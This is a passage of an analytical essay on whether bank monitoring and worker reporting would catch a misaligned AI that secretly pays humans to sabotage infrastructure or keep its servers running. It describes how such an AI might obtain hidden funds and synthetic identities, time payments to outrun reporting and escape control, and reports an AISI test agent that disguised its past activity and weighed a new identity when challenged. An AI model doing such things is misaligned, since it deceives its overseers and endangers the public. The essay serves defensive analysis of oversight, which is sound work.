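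### What an AI would still need

The fourth step is that an AI could pay as discreetly as human criminals, which is a fairly low standard. Russia's paymasters rarely tried hard to hide their payments to saboteurs, which RUSI sees as a sign that they expected little risk of timely detection. An AI that can manage a company's accounts could presumably be at least as careful, and it could pay many people at once without tiring or boasting about it.

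An AI would first need money. If it spent its owner's money, the payments would appear in the owner's accounts, where a bookkeeper might ask why a technician was paid $8,000. If it stole the money, the victim might report the theft. It could earn money through honest work, but those earnings would normally go to its owner, so the AI would have to keep some of them secretly. A criminal gang or an intelligence service has its own funds and doesn't have to hide its spending from an employer.

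An AI would also need an identity that a bank accepts, though this obstacle is getting weaker. FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* reports that criminals have combined stolen documents with their own details to create synthetic identities, which they have used to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. According to Business Standard, FATF also expects AI agents to help launderers, for example by running millions of accounts that receive and pass on money, but this forecast concerns agents working for criminals. Banks also keep monitoring customers after they open an account, so an AI that opened one could still be detected.

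The AI may find trustworthy people the hardest thing to get. Human criminals can pay in cash, and the teenager who set fire to the IKEA store got a used car. An AI without a body would need somebody to hand over the banknotes or the keys, and that person could steal the money, talk to the police or demand more. Gangs reduce this risk partly through family ties, long acquaintance and the threat of violence. An AI recruiting strangers online has none of these at first, although it might build a reputation for paying promptly.

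An AI that paid electronically to avoid using human helpers would leave records that cash doesn't. Its payments could be easier to trace than a human criminal's cash payments, even if no software flagged them at the time. The fourth step is therefore plausible for an AI with a competent human accomplice, but doubtful for one working alone with today's accounts and wallets.

### One payment or fifty

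Even if the first four steps were right, the fifth wouldn't follow for an AI that made many payments. Suppose the chance of noticing any one payment is *p*, and that noticing one payment has no effect on the chance of noticing another. Then the chance of noticing at least one of *n* payments is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a campaign of 50 payments, small differences in *p* matter a great deal:

| Chance of noticing each payment | Chance of noticing at least one of 50 | Payments needed for an even chance |
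|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% | 347 |
| 1% | 39% | 69 |
| 5% | 92% | 14 |

The first row uses the UN's interception rate as if it were a detection rate, as the five-step argument does. Even at that rate, an AI that paid 50 workers would have a 10% risk of at least one payment being exposed. If the chance per payment were instead 0.08% or 1.6%, the rough figures calculated earlier for an investigator asking about a bribe, the risk would be about 4% or 55%.

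An AI that has to pay only one technician does not face this disadvantage of scale. No one knows how many people an AI would have to pay, but the number would depend on whether the goal was to disable one site or to keep many data centers running for months.

The chances of detecting each payment probably also wouldn't be independent. Copies of the same AI might pay everyone in much the same way, and different banks tend to look for similar patterns. If one bank's software can't detect that kind of payment, other banks' software may not detect it either.

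Suppose there is a 20% chance that banks can recognize this kind of payment, in which case they notice 5% of them. Otherwise they notice none. The average chance of noticing each payment is still 1%, but the chance of noticing at least one of 50 is 20% × 92%, or about 18%, instead of the 39% it would be if each payment independently had a 1% chance. It is lower because repeating the payment doesn't help banks notice it if they can't recognize it.

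However, similar payments can be easier to connect once someone has found the first, as with the wallet that paid three saboteurs in Europe. Before any such tracing, banks notice half a payment on average in both calculations. Dependence between the payments makes it more likely that banks notice none of them, but it may also make one detection more valuable, because if investigators can trace the other payments from it, they may end the whole campaign.

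### Detection before and after the act

Monitoring can't prevent a blackout if it detects the payment only afterward. The technician's bank could lawfully take ten weeks to report his $8,000, and investigators would then need time to read the report and act on it.

In a long campaign, this delay means that the last payments can't be reported in time. Suppose the AI pays one new worker each week for 50 weeks, and all 50 act right after the last payment. If a report takes ten weeks, only the first 40 payments can lead to one in time. If each payment has a 1% chance of leading to a report, the delay lowers the chance of at least one timely report from 39% to 33%. If the AI paid all 50 workers in the week before the attack, the chance would be practically zero, however good the software was.

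When a recruiter pays only afterward, as in some of the sabotage cases, his messages promising the money may still give a warning.

The value of late detection depends on what the AI is trying to do. If the police find the paymaster after one arson attack, they may prevent further attacks. If an AI bribes workers to keep its servers running over several months, there may also be time to trace the money and replace the workers. But if a single act would let the AI escape human control for good, discovering the payment a month later would not help.

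Human criminals and spies are different because the authorities can usually punish them even after the harm is done. Aldrich Ames was arrested too late to save the agents he had betrayed, but he still went to prison. Official statistics count such a case as a success, so a record of convictions can overstate how useful monitoring would be against a one-time attack.

### Whom monitoring deters

The threat of prison would not deter an AI. Krook explains that the law treats an AI as software or property, without the legal personality or guilty mind that a criminal conviction requires. Banks could close its accounts and courts could take the money, but that money might belong to an innocent company.

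A misaligned AI might nevertheless have more to lose from discovery than most launderers. If a bank's report exposes one transfer, a drug trafficker may lose that money but continue his business. If the report leads back to an AI, the developers could shut it down or retrain it, and it could lose any chance of achieving its goals. An AI that understood this might decide that a 39% chance of exposure, or even a 4% chance, was far too high.

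That would deter only an AI that expected to do well by waiting. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within months would have little to lose by trying. To be deterred, an AI would also have to believe that investigators would trace a detected payment to it and not only to an accomplice.

AISI's test offers a little evidence on this. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The risk of discovery changed how the agent behaved without making it stop. But AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were affecting real people.

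Suppose the technician puts the cost of losing his job and going to prison at $500,000. If he cared about nothing but money, he would accept $8,000 only if he thought the chance of getting caught was below 1.6%. That equals the more optimistic of the two estimates of the chance that an investigator would ask his bank about the payment, so bank monitoring alone might barely deter him.

He could get caught in many other ways, though. If a substation failed, investigators would start with the people who had access to it, perhaps only a few dozen. They could subpoena those people's bank records and find an unexplained $8,000. The records would then help convict the technician even if the bank's software had never flagged the payment. That prospect can deter him, so the value of keeping payment records doesn't depend only on how many payments banks detect.

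RUSI found little such deterrence among Russia's recruits. Prosecutors often charge them only with the visible crime, such as arson, and the penalties are too small to deter others. But a technician with a pension and a security clearance would risk much more than most of those recruits. A worker whom the AI had deceived about the job's purpose wouldn't be deterred at all, since he wouldn't know there was anything to get caught for.

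### When the worker reports the offer

Every worker an AI approaches can also report the offer. An AI that wanted five workers and persuaded one in ten of the people it approached would have to make about 50 offers. If each person independently had a 5% chance of reporting the offer, the chance of at least one report would be 92%. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one report would still be 39%.

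A worker's report has big advantages over a bank's. It can arrive before any money has moved, and it includes what the recruiter asked for, which a bank can only guess at. The worker doesn't need to know he is dealing with an AI, because a stranger's offer to buy access codes is alarming whoever makes it. If the recruiter gave him an account number or wallet address, investigators can search for other people paid from it.

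The reporting rates in this example are invented, and people may report such offers much less often. Some would take the message for spam or a scam, and others might fear that receiving it would make their employer suspect them. An AI might also choose to approach workers who show signs of debt or resentment, and they could be less likely than the average worker to report an offer.

A refusal also gives little warning if the right people never hear about it. In AISI's test, the maintainer turned down the malicious code, and a member of the public suspected it and opened it in a secure environment. But AISI discovered the incident because its own security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. The people who had spotted the code probably didn't know that AISI was running the agent.

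Employers and governments can make reports more likely. RUSI recommends rewarding people who report recruitment attempts or suspicious financial offers. It also recommends public campaigns that explain how recruitment works, why recruiters target certain people, and the possible penalties for cooperating. In late 2025, the Polish government announced plans for an app for citizens to report suspicious activity.

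RUSI doesn't give evidence on how well rewards work, but the incentive is clear. A technician who is offered $8,000 for his access codes, and knows his employer would pay him $10,000 to report the offer, can make more money by doing so. The employer would have to investigate some false reports from people who wanted the reward. But it would start with a named worker and a specific request, and it could change the access codes the same day.
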